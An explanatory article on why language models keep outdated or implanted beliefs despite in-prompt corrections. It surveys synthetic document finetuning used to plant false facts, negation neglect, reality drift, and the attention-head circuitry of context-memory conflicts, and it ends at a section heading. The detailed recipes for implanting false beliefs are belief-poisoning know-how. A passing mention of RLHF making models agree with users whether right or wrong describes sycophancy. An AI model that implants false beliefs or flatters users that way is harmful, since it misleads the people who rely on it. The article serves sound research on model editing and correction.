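# Why Fine-Tuned Language Models Keep Outdated Beliefs After Being Corrected in the Prompt

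## Stale beliefs, corrections and what it means for a correction to work

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and many people use them to look up facts. Much of what a model answers comes from its training, which ends on some date, and some of that information is false from the start or becomes false later. Retraining is expensive, so people mostly correct a model by writing the right information into the conversation. This often works, but sometimes the model keeps answering or acting as if nobody had corrected it.

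Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models to treat 450°F as the standard oven temperature for a cake, instead of the usual 350°F. If a user tells such a model that cakes bake at 350°F, the model may repeat that figure in its next sentence and still set the oven to 450°F in a program it writes afterward. Whether the correction has worked therefore depends on which output one checks.

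### Weights and prompt

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns text into a prediction. Given the text so far, x, a model with weights w computes a probability p_w(t | x) for every token t (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software running the model picks a token, appends it to x and repeats. The prompt is whatever x contains when the answer begins: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, and any documents or tool results the software has added. A correction can appear in any of these.

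Training changes the weights, w. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and gradually adjusts the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. If most recipes in that text give 350°F, "350" becomes more probable after a sentence about cakes and ovens. Instruction tuning continues the adjustment on examples of instructions paired with good responses, so that the model learns to answer requests rather than only continue text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or score responses, a second model usually learns to predict their scores, and training shifts the weights towards responses that score well. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe the whole sequence as learning first to predict text and then to produce text that is "in some sense desirable". Both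 aims often favour true statements, though neither is the same as aiming for truth.

A prompt changes x but not w. The sentence about 350°F alters the probabilities only while the software keeps it in x. A new conversation starts without it, and the model answers from the same weights. Some products save notes about a user and paste them into later prompts, but those notes are also only text in x. A model's parametric knowledge is what it answers from its weights alone, with nothing relevant in the prompt. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, distinguishes this from contextual knowledge, which the prompt supplies, and calls a contradiction between the two a context-memory conflict. An in-context correction deliberately creates such a conflict.

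In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) distinguish a model, which is a set of weights, from an instance, which is those weights together with the particular text they are processing. They had two models reason about the same case five separate times and asked repeatedly for a probability after each round. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers was associated with which reasoning text preceded the question. Instances with identical weights can therefore come to act on different beliefs, and a successful correction in the prompt changes only one instance.

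### What counts as a belief

Here, a belief is a claim that the model acts on across direct questions, tasks and inferences. For example, the cake model answers 450°F when asked for the temperature, sets 450°F when asked to write code for a smart oven, and assumes ovens that run that hot when asked to estimate a bakery's equipment budget. Slocum and colleagues used all these kinds of test and had another model judge whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one. They dropped ambiguous responses, so a belief rate from their study is a share of the remaining responses. A stale belief is a belief from training that is false or out of date when the model is used.

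Many philosophers and some computer scientists think it is an overstatement to call what a model has "beliefs". Herrmann and Levinstein cite sceptics who doubt that language models could have anything resembling beliefs, even in principle. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, warn that even if models have degrees of confidence, the experiments that measure them may not track the truth, in which case most published attributions are false. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe practical problems: a model's apparent beliefs shift with context far more than an animal's do, nobody is sure what goals to assume when inferring them, and in pure conversation there are no actions to check the words against.

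The reply is to give up the claim about inner states. Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett and attribute a belief to a system to the extent that doing so predicts its behaviour. Smolin and Wilder made this measurable. They took 500 cases in each of three settings (screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, forecasting social science experiments) and put sixteen different prompts to the model about each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. Then they asked whether a single number z between 0 and 1, read as the degree of belief, could account for all sixteen responses. For a yes-or-no decision j the assumed relation is

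logit Pr(a_j = 1 | z) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), with β_j > 0,

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), α_j captures how readily the model says yes to that prompt at all, and β_j how sharply its answer follows the belief. Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some responses and predicted the rest. For the most capable models the predictions put outcomes in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, and for weak models much less often.

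Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept these numbers and still deny that models believe anything. This objection matters little for stale beliefs, because predicting whether the oven program will contain 450°F requires only that the model behave consistently. Smolin and Wilder's cases concerned uncertain matters described in the prompt rather than facts fixed in training, so their result supports using the word "belief" but leaves open how beliefs respond to correction. The word also fits only loosely when a model behaves inconsistently. After Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

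### Three kinds of correction

The least informative correction is a bare warning that the model's training contained an error, which leaves the model to find the error itself. Slocum and colleagues used a system prompt that began "You were just finetuned on something false" and went on to ask for an answer based on common sense and first principles. A contradicting statement, such as "Cakes do not bake at 450°F," identifies the false claim but gives neither a new value nor a reason. A replacement fact with evidence gives both, for example 350°F and a page from a baking textbook that supports it.

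Real messages fall in between, and the most common kind gives a new value without evidence. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) studies such messages using trivia questions that small open models get wrong from pretraining. It separates the effect of what the simulated user does (asks again, agrees, objects) from the effect of any answer the user's message contains. On 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong after one request to answer again, further requests fixed two errors. Neither starting a fresh chat nor offering the option to abstain fixed any. Supplying the correct answer fixed 75 to 95% of them, depending on the phrasing. An objection with no alternative ("I think that's wrong") made answers, including correct ones, less stable but no more likely to be right.

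Evidence followed the same pattern when Tran gave the models one retrieved sentence. Sentences containing the answer repaired 67 to 76% of the persistent errors, and those without it repaired at most 16%, however Tran scored the responses. For this kind of error, then, a correction works almost entirely by supplying the replacement value. It is less clear whether the models adopt the new belief. On two other question sets, 70 to 91% of the newly correct answers from Qwen2.5 and Llama-3-8B repeated the user's string word for word, which a model can do without adopting the belief.

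### What can happen afterwards

Five outcomes are worth keeping apart. For the cake model they look like this:

| Outcome | Next answer | Oven program | Much later in the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model adopts the new fact | 350°F | 350°F | 350°F |
| It rejects the new fact | 450°F, perhaps with an argument | 450°F | 450°F |
| It repeats the new fact and credits the prompt | "According to your message, 350°F" | 450°F | 450°F |
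| It treats the new fact as hypothetical | 350°F | 350°F, as part of the supposed scenario | 450°F, once the user drops the scenario |
| It adopts the new fact and relapses | 350°F | 350°F | 450°F |

Four of the five rows have 350°F in the first column. A test that checks only the next answer cannot distinguish these four, and a crude scoring rule may even miss the rejection. Tran's automatic scorer accepts any answer that contains the correct string, so, as Tran warns, it credits "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" when Hopper is right. It would also accept "450°F, not 350°F" as a corrected answer. Such open rejection does occur in one reasoning trace from Slocum and colleagues, where a model grants that 350°F is common advice but still settles on 450°F.

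A model's failure to act on a correction it has repeated is easiest to see in longer pieces of work. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two Gemini 2.5 models ambiguous requests and clarified them a turn later. In their illustration of the failure, an assistant polishes a memo for a board meeting, and the user then explains that it is for an engineering postmortem. The assistant acknowledges this and adds root causes, but the memo keeps the polished tone meant for the board. In their tests, traces of the abandoned reading scored 0.125 on average in writing tasks and 0.256 in coding tasks, where an early assumption gets built into interfaces and control flow. The models made these assumptions within a conversation, and trained beliefs may behave differently. Still, the results are a reason to check whether the work itself reflects a correction, even when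 the model has acknowledged it.

It is harder to spot when a model treats a correction as hypothetical, because the model does act on the new claim for a while. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini a system prompt saying that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very difficult to talk Gemini out of the new identity. The effect disappeared when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen". They took this contrast as a sign that some prompts change what a model believes while others only start a role-play. Pressing the model is one way to find out which has happened. When Slocum and colleagues instructed a model to pretend that a false fact was true, it did so on ordinary questions but largely stopped once they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning.

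The closest evidence on relapse concerns users' requirements, not trained facts. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports tests in which the user replaces a requirement partway through. Across ten models, 649 tasks that had succeeded before the revision failed after it, and in 201 of these (31%) the response contained the value that the user had replaced. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a long conversation about chakras shifted a model's internal representations. One further exchange, in which the model criticised its own earlier answers, only partly reversed the shift.

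A challenged model may also replace the old value with another wrong one. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), when challenged on wrong answers to answerable questions, Claude kept the old answer in 57 to 59% of cases, corrected it in 12 to 24%, and gave a new wrong answer in the remaining 20 to 29%. In the cake example, the model would switch from 450°F to 400°F, which is also wrong, and a test that only checked whether 450°F was gone would count this as a success.

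### High-salience corrections

"High-salience correction" has no settled definition, but a workable one rates a correction on five features that anyone can check before the model responds. These are its position (directly before the question or forty pages earlier in a retrieved document, for example), its wording (flat or hedged), the evidence given for it, how often it appears, and its source, which may be the operator, a named fact-checker or an anonymous web page. "Some bakers prefer 350°F", stated once in the middle of a long article, scores low on all five. "Cakes bake at 350°F, not 450°F" scores high if it appears just above the question, cites a named textbook and is repeated in the system prompt.

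Some features of the text in a prompt are associated with models using it more. Augenstein's group tested models on claims paired with real evidence from the web. The models made more use of text from fact-checking sites, which Augenstein attributes to its assertive and direct language. They also made more use of text that resembled the question or was published after the claim, and they were less faithful to long texts. References to external sources hardly correlated with use, although a human reader might well count them in a text's favour.

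That last result could not exist if salience meant success. Suppose one called a correction salient only when the model took it up. "Salient corrections change beliefs" would then be true by definition, and a model that ignored a prominent correction would turn out, after the fact, never to have received one. The warning that Slocum and colleagues put in the system prompt is explicit and prominent in both position and wording, and it lowered belief in most implanted facts only slightly. A definition by success would erase the very observation that needs explaining. (Slocum and colleagues also use the word "salience", for a different thing: how readily a model brings up its implanted fact when nobody has asked.)

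### Three origins of a belief

What a correction has to overcome also depends on how the belief got into the weights. The model picks up pretraining beliefs from its original text, without anyone choosing them. These include Tran's trivia errors and every fact that has changed since the text collection ended. For the changed facts, the weights hold the old value and perhaps nothing about the new one.

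Implanted beliefs are false claims that researchers add to a finished model by training it further, which is called fine-tuning. The 450°F cake belief was implanted with synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains the model on many generated documents that treat the claim as true. Experimenters know exactly what the added training contained, but Smith and colleagues insist that they must still test whether the model holds the belief, as they would for any other. Implanted beliefs also differ from naturally stale ones. A model trained to say 450°F has very probably read thousands of recipes at 350°F beforehand, so a user's correction matches older knowledge in the same weights. The model has no such knowledge to support a user who reports last month's election result. Measurements on implanted beliefs may therefore make correction look easier than it is for outdated facts, or harder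 if the fine-tuning was unusually intense.

Beliefs shaped by RLHF come from what raters rewarded, and they are more likely to concern the model itself than outside facts such as oven temperatures. Smith and colleagues describe what is probably a related case: after training to refuse certain requests, models sometimes deny abilities that they show elsewhere, and it is an open question whether they detect the contradiction. RLHF also affects how models respond to correction. Tran cites earlier work by Perez and colleagues in which this kind of training increased models' tendency to adopt a user's stated view, right or wrong. RLHF can therefore give a model a false belief about itself and also make it quicker to agree with anyone who disputes that belief.

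## How fine-tuning writes a belief into the weights

Most controlled evidence on how a single claim enters a model's weights comes from experiments that implant beliefs with synthetic document finetuning (SDF). The method imitates pretraining on a small scale by training the model on documents written as if everyone already knew, for example, that cakes bake at 450°F.

### From a claim to a training set

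SDF begins with a description of that world, which Slocum and colleagues call a universe context. It contains several paragraphs of background, supporting reasoning and consequences. Without it, the documents would contradict one another. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, some documents might give the year a different length while others explained why it stayed the same. One false claim that Slocum and colleagues tested is that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that follow Fibonacci ratios. Its context includes an invented discoverer, Dr Elena Marconi, a study of 14 million trades and a hedge fund that profits from the effect. After training, a model asked to repair a trading algorithm built the effect into its code and cited Marconi's research.

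A language model then lists kinds of document in which the claim might appear, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It thinks of specific documents of each kind, drafts them, then criticises and revises the drafts. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes a similar method in more detail. For each claim, one model writes the context, six to ten key facts and eighteen document types. A second model writes the documents in six registers, from encyclopedic to casual, and at three lengths. Some documents state the claim outright, while others assume it, mention it in passing or elaborate on it. An editing pass then removes placeholders, hedging and any allusion to the true fact, so the false value never appears alongside the true one in the training text.

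For the training itself, Slocum and colleagues put the same short tag at the start of every synthetic document. They mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train a finished chat model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, to predict the text token by token. For a document of T tokens x_1, …, x_T, training lowers the loss

L(w) = − Σ_t m_t · log p_w(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where m_t is 0 for the tokens of the tag and 1 for all others. Setting m_t to 0 is called masking: the model reads the tag but does not learn to produce it. The synthetic documents average about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens per claim, and cost roughly $80 to generate with a small commercial model.

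Slocum and colleagues freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension, the rank, limits how complex the change can be. The researchers normally use rank 64. At rank 1, the smallest possible, one pass through the documents worked much worse, but ten passes produced a strong belief. A belief can therefore fit into a very small change to the weights if the training repeats it often enough.

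### Why the training set needs a tag and web pages

SDF also works without the tag and the web pages, but the model then brings up its new belief where it does not belong. One false claim in the study was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had excellent trial results and won unanimous approval in the United States. Models trained on this claim could mention Relyvrio when a user asked for advice about a career in healthcare policy, or include its trial results in a scene for a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson.

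Slocum and colleagues attribute this habit to the narrowness of the training text. When nearly every document concerns one drug, a model can lower its loss by becoming more likely to mention that drug in any context. The web pages counteract this because they hardly ever mention Relyvrio. The tag also helps because it signals when to expect the drug, and users never type it. With both, the belief stayed about as strong and the model mentioned it much less often, though still somewhat more than the original model did.

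The same experiments tested whether models could identify a false belief when told only that their training contained an error. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently been fine-tuned on false information and asked what it was. Models trained without the tag and web pages sometimes named the right subject, but they did so about as often when told that the information was true. They were apparently naming whatever subject they produced most readily, and showed no sign of recognising the claim as false. Models trained with the tag and web pages almost never named the right subject.

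Other ways of making the belief less intrusive can weaken it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing text. Using fewer synthetic documents or adding unrelated pretraining text reduced the activations' bias towards the implanted subject, but also affected how far the model's answers agreed with the false fact. Slocum and colleagues found that, on a small model, adding web text reduced this bias and preserved the belief, but required more computation.

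Some researchers have the opposite problem. *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, on models that could state an implanted fact when asked but didn't use it in the tasks where it was supposed to apply. To make the fact come up more, the researchers dropped the tag and, in some experiments, the web pages too, and wrote documents closer to the task. When a model is refactoring TypeScript code, a general statement that European regulators prefer defensive programming might have no effect, but a document saying that compliance requires try-catch blocks when refactoring TypeScript services is more likely to affect the code.

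### What makes an implanted belief stronger

To find out which qualities of the documents matter, Slocum and colleagues started with a deliberately poor set. These documents contradicted the universe context in places, supported the claim only vaguely and contained leftovers such as "[Name Here]". They then had a model revise the set to improve one quality at a time. Making the documents more consistent with the context strengthened the belief substantially, as did stating its content more clearly and directly. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect.

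The apparent authority of a document made little difference either, though a human reader would probably trust a claim from a national academy more than the same claim with no named source. Replacing the people and institutions in finished documents with famous real ones, believable fictional ones, or none at all left belief about the same. Putting technical language into lay terms did lower belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is hard to say what caused the drop.

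To test the effect of variety, the researchers held the total at 40,000 documents and changed the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. More varied prompts hardly affected answers to direct questions but greatly improved performance on indirect ones, such as estimates that depend on the claim only through several steps. A model trained only on paraphrases can therefore answer 450°F when asked directly but fail to use that temperature when it plans a bakery.

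The belief usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. For fairly plausible claims, repeated passes over a smaller set could replace some of the unique documents. This weakened belief more when the claim was less plausible. For a false claim about a programming comment, cutting the number of unique documents to 2,000 while keeping the amount of training fixed lowered the share of scored answers to open questions that reflected the belief from 80% to 50%.

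How hard a claim is to implant depends heavily on what the model already knows. Slocum and colleagues sort their claims into four classes:

| Class | Relation to earlier training | Example of a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| After knowledge cutoff | No training text contradicts it | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Before knowledge cutoff | Contradicts reports of a recent event, but not basic knowledge | Golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
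| Subtle | Sounds plausible, but contradicts technical knowledge on inspection | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | Contradicts basic science or history | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

These classes are rules of thumb, so the researchers also looked for a measure that would predict success. Asking the original model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted little. The probability that the original model gave to the false answers in multiple-choice questions was a better predictor. Across 24 claims, it accounted for about 60% of the variation on most tests of belief after training (r² near 0.6). A model therefore tends to take up a claim more easily when its weights already make that claim probable.

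Belief in the implanted claims stayed level or rose with model size across three model families with between 1 and 72 billion weights, so a larger model is not necessarily harder to change. Slocum and colleagues also trained one set of models on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about SDF, the method used to implant the claims, before implanting anything. These models later believed the claims just as strongly as models without that training.

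### Training on documents marked as false

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a clear label would prevent this by putting a notice at the top of every document, saying that the text was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also identified the untrue parts. Both notices weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in other claims. When asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the notice and recognised that the documents were false.

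In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents that presented false claims and marked them as false. Training raised the belief rate, the share of responses that treated a claim as true, from 2.5% to 88.6%. Training on the same kind of documents without the marks gave 92.4%, so the marks lowered belief by less than four percentage points. When the marked documents were only in the prompt and the weights were unchanged, the rate was 15.3%. The model could evidently use the marks when they were in its prompt, but training on the marked documents taught it the claims and largely failed to teach it that they were false.

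Adding true accounts of the same matters to the documents lowered the belief rate to 39.9%. Moving the negation into the sentence that contained the claim lowered it much further, to 0% and 7%.

The loss function suggests an explanation. Suppose that a page begins with a warning and later says "Bake the cake at 450°F". Training raises the probability of "450" given everything earlier on the page, including the warning. The model could learn to expect 450°F only on pages with such a warning, or it could learn to expect 450°F everywhere. Both lower the loss equally well, because every page about cakes in the training set has the warning. Adding pages that correctly say 350°F changes this, because expecting 450°F everywhere then produces errors on those pages. If the sentence instead reads "Cakes do not bake at 450°F", the model learns to produce the denial itself.

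This account fits the figures, though they do not prove it. It also explains why the document tag keeps a model from bringing up its belief in unrelated conversations, even though the model still holds the belief when no tag is present. The model learns from the ordinary web pages that untagged text is rarely about Relyvrio, but those pages do not contradict what the synthetic documents say about the drug.

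A label marking facts as false can keep a model from believing them if it changes the role in which the model speaks. In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations instead of documents, with a system prompt that called the facts false and told the model to pretend they were true. Once the researchers removed this prompt, the model no longer showed the belief. They suggest that training had changed how the model plays a part but not its ordinary answers. The same instruction at the top of a document weakened implantation without fully preventing it.

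How far negation neglect extends is uncertain, partly because it may depend on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. A high rate might make the model absorb a claim before it learns the accompanying negation. Sutradhar and Roger met a related problem while training a model to believe whatever claim appears in a special part of its prompt. At the lowest of three learning rates, the model's belief without that part of the prompt stayed at its untrained level. At two and four times that rate, the belief leaked into conversations that lacked it. When they trained only on documents, the belief leaked heavily even at the lowest rate, so they had to add ordinary conversations as a contrast.

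LoRA raises a different doubt, since a small addition to the weights might be able to store a claim but not its qualification. The evidence on this is only indirect. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, changed all the weights of a 14-billion-weight model and still produced a strong belief in the invented things the documents described. SDF therefore does not depend on LoRA, but their documents carried no warnings, so the experiment did not test whether LoRA is why qualifications are lost.

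Pretraining text includes a great deal of fiction, satire and debunked myth, yet models do not end up believing all of it. This may be because pretraining text, unlike the marked documents, also contains true accounts of the same subjects and sentences that directly deny the myths. If so, negation neglect is mainly a hazard of narrow training sets, and the 88.6% figure should not be read as an estimate of the effect of warning labels in large, varied ones.

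### Damage to the rest of the model

SDF can also change beliefs that are unrelated to the documents. Nutter and colleagues asked models whether various things were real or fictional and measured the probability of each answer. After SDF on documents describing hidden quirks, such as a tendency towards self-promotion, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, the company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3% in the original model. For Harry Potter, the figure rose from 1% to 55%. The researchers call this effect reality drift.

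Training on a single false claim also causes drift. Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 models on one claim each and tested them with invented names such as the mineral "orrenite". On average, the models gave these names a 34% chance of being real, compared with under 1% before training. The gap between real and invented things, where 1 means perfect separation, fell from 0.938 to 0.620. Confidence in real things did not fall, so by this measure the models had become more credulous but no more doubtful. The evidence from the models' activations is less clear. When Nutter and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read judgements of truth from the activations, the gap also shrank, but mainly because the scores for real things fell.

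Other abilities get worse as well. When Nutter and colleagues implanted five of the false claims from *Negation Neglect* in Qwen3-14B, its average score on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and tool use dropped from 78.9 to 63.6. Its preferences also became less stable. To measure this, the researchers had the model choose between pairs of items, fitted the probability P that it would prefer one to the other, and averaged |2P − 1| over the pairs. On a scale from 0 for random choices to 100 for perfectly consistent ones, the score fell from 65.3 to 30.6. Højmark and Scheurer report that some models no longer stop at the end of an answer and instead continue into random text. This affected between 2% and 10% of responses from gpt-oss-120b and almost none from Kimi K2.5.

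Much of the damage seems to come from training on documents after the model has already learned to be an assistant. When Nutter and colleagues mixed the documents into an earlier stage of training and did the instruction tuning afterwards, the model believed in the target entities, but its belief in unrelated made-up ones was only five points higher than a control model's. Redoing instruction tuning for every new belief would take a lot of compute, so they propose grafting. They train a weight change Δ on the pretrained model, before any instruction tuning, and add it to the weights of the finished chat model, giving w_chat + Δ.

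For the five false claims, grafting produced a somewhat weaker belief than ordinary SDF (82 out of 100, compared with 93), but the average ability score was 78.1, almost the same as in the original model, and the preference score was 60.1. The weaker belief does not explain these scores, because an ordinary SDF model already showed most of the damage when its training was stopped early, at about the same belief strength. Grafting also helped on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion weights, though it avoided only 37% of the reality drift there.

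The masked document tag offers some protection too. In a test by Nutter and colleagues, it reduced average belief in made-up things from 59%, the level after ordinary SDF, to 28%. But it also weakened the behaviour that the training was meant to instil. Højmark and Scheurer's decision to drop the tag may therefore have a drawback beyond intrusive mentions.

### Correcting a belief by further training

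Suppose a shop fine-tunes a model on its policy manual, which gives customers 30 days to return a purchase, and then shortens the period to 14 days. The results on marked documents suggest that if the shop retrains the model on its archive with the old pages stamped "superseded", the model may learn the 30-day rule without learning that it no longer applies. It would be safer to remove those pages or rewrite their sentences to deny the old rule ("The return period is no longer 30 days"). The rewritten sentences don't give the new period, so the training set also needs documents that state the 14-day rule.

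Slocum and colleagues' findings on implanting false claims should help with writing documents that teach a model a new policy. The documents should agree with one another and state the rule plainly, but making them look official adds little. Most importantly, they should be varied, because a model trained only on paraphrases of the new policy may tell a customer that the refund window is 14 days and still write a refund program that allows 30.

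A surprising change is probably harder to train into a model than a minor one, because the old weights make it improbable. Slocum and colleagues chose newsworthy true events from after the model's knowledge cutoff, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and made false versions in which nothing had happened. The false versions tended to be more plausible to the original model. For a model with outdated information, too, the likelier guess is usually that nothing has changed, and a correction has to overcome that.

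Almost all of this evidence comes from training models towards falsehoods. The loss function does not measure truth, so there is no obvious reason for the same methods to fail on true claims. Restoring an overwritten true belief might take fewer documents, since traces of it may survive. The side effects do not depend on whether the new claim is true. A developer who retrains a finished chat model for every correction risks damaging it each time, which is a reason to collect corrections and add them before instruction tuning, or to try grafting.

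Retraining can also create the next outdated belief. If the shop changes its return period again next year, the 14-day rule will still be in the weights. A correction in the prompt may not override it, because the rule was implanted by much the same method as the 450°F cake belief, and beliefs implanted this way often survive direct contradiction.

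## How the weights and the prompt compete when the model answers

When a prompt contradicts a trained belief, the model computes a probability for each possible next token using both the weights and the prompt, without looking up the two claims and comparing them. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which the weights had the larger effect. LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, was given a document saying that Argentina had won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, the model answered "Two", which had been right until December 2022.

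### Two answers and their scores

Before producing a token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A token t with logit z_t gets

p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_u exp(z_u),

where the sum runs over all tokens u. If only two answers have any real chance, the gap between their logits settles the matter:

p(new) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_new − z_old))).

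The numbers below are invented for illustration. Suppose that "Two" leads "Three" by 3 without the document. Adding the document raises "Three" relative to "Two", and the size of that increase is the correction's effect.

| Correction | New answer's logit minus old answer's | Probability of the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | 5% |
| Worth 2 | −1 | 27% |
| Worth 5 | +2 | 88% |

The weaker correction makes the new answer more than five times as likely, but the model still usually gives the old one. If the software always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), the user sees "Two" every time and may conclude that the model ignored the document.

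The same correction would succeed against a weaker belief. If "Two" led by only 1, a correction worth 2 would take "Three" to 73%. Sometimes there is no lead at all. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models with prompts that contradicted pretrained facts, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". When the prompt named the wrong author for a book, small models almost never gave the right one. But several of them could not name the author without the false statement either, so they had no stored answer. Larger models had stored more of the facts and also kept to them more often when the prompt contradicted them.

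### Where the scores come from

These language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to these numbers. Part of what a layer adds comes from attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and the rest comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes the logits from the residual stream at the final position. Researchers can therefore estimate how far a given component pushes the model towards "Two" or "Three".

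When the model is about to answer, some attention heads copy the name or number in the prompt by attending to it and raising its logit. Researchers call these context heads. Other heads, called memory heads, raise the logit of the stored answer. Feed-forward networks also supply stored facts. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) reviews a common account that treats these networks as key-value memories, in which a pattern in the residual stream, such as one representing Argentina and World Cup wins, acts as a key and triggers an output that favours the associated answer. The survey also describes a rival hypothesis that attention matters more for storing knowledge, so the role of each component is not settled.

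A correction can fail in two ways. Copying heads can lose information from the prompt while the model generates its answer, and feed-forward networks can overwrite that information with stored knowledge (Sun and colleagues, cited in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, 2026).

Fouilhé's group used the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to the residual stream after each earlier layer, as if processing had stopped there. In every model family they tested, the scores for the stored answer and the prompt's answer separated clearly only in the second half of the network. The components that produce the model's preference may have acted earlier, before researchers could read it from the residual stream.

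### Testing what a component does

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, concluded that attention maps gave little insight into how models weigh information. They contradicted Llama 3 models about world capitals and examined the models' attention to the words of the false statement. When the statement cited a country's president, the models attended mostly to the word "The". The attention patterns did not match how often the models adopted the false capital.

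A more direct test is to change a component and see whether the answer changes. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, multiply a component's output by a number α and measure

E[ P(y | x, with M replaced by αM) − P(y | x) ],

the average change in the probability of an answer y to a prompt x. Setting α to 0 knocks the component out. If knocking out a head lowers the probability of the old answer, the head was contributing to it in that prompt. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) uses related tests on conflicts between stored facts and retrieved text or images. They include removing feed-forward layers, blocking attention from the question's subject to the retrieved text up to a chosen layer, and back-patching, which copies activations from a later layer into an earlier one. These tests also count answers that match neither source, which is a useful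 precaution because an intervention can suppress the stored answer simply by damaging the model.

Nearly all experiments of this kind take facts the model learned in pretraining and contradict them in the prompt with false statements, which researchers can produce in any number. A false statement affects the logits in the same way as a true correction. The experiments do not cover beliefs implanted by fine-tuning, which may involve different components of the model.

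### Heads that switch roles

In earlier work, Jin and colleagues assumed that each influential head promotes either memory or context. If so, one could make a model accept corrections by switching off its memory heads. Li and colleagues tested this idea on a small Gemma model with questions about capitals. They gave the model the wrong capital either in a single sentence or in a coherent paragraph arguing for it. They took the four heads whose removal most shifted the model toward the prompt's answer in the single-sentence condition, then removed each of them again in the paragraph condition.

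| Head removed | Change in probability of the prompt's answer, one sentence | Change, coherent paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Two of the four heads switched roles, acting as memory heads when the prompt contained a bare sentence and as context heads when it contained a full argument. Li and colleagues attribute this to differences in what the heads receive from earlier layers. They also argue on theoretical grounds that ordinary training encourages single heads to serve both memory and context. Four heads in one model are a small sample, but tests on whole layers gave similar results. Knocking out almost any layer made the stored answer less likely when nothing in the prompt contradicted it and more likely when a coherent paragraph contradicted it.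 No layer had the same effect in all conditions.

A developer who switches off the head in layer 9 so that the model accepts one-line corrections would therefore make it less responsive to a well-argued correction. Removing more heads does not solve the problem. Li and colleagues ranked heads by how much removing each one helped the model give its stored answer despite a coherent false paragraph. The probability of that answer rose from 0.03 to 0.12 when they removed the top-ranked head and to 0.24 when they removed the top three, but it was only 0.14 when they removed ten. Each removal changes the input to later heads, so a head that was harmful in the intact model may become useful once others are gone.

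Li and colleagues' method, Just Run Twice (JUICE), tries to avoid both problems. It first scores each head on a handful of examples and keeps only those whose effect has the same direction in every type of conflict. It then runs the model on the prompt twice, recording the chosen heads' outputs in the first run and adding scaled copies of them to the same heads' outputs in the second. Earlier interventions cannot distort the recordings, because the first run has none. The scaling can favour either memory or context. Li and colleagues report that JUICE beat earlier methods in most comparisons across 11 datasets and six models.

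Jin's method, PH3, shows why the selection matters. In one set of tests with coherent false paragraphs, a version of PH3 raised the share of stored answers from 0.2% to 42.4%. On prompts with no conflict, however, it cut accuracy from 78.1% to 61.2%.

### Amplifying the correction

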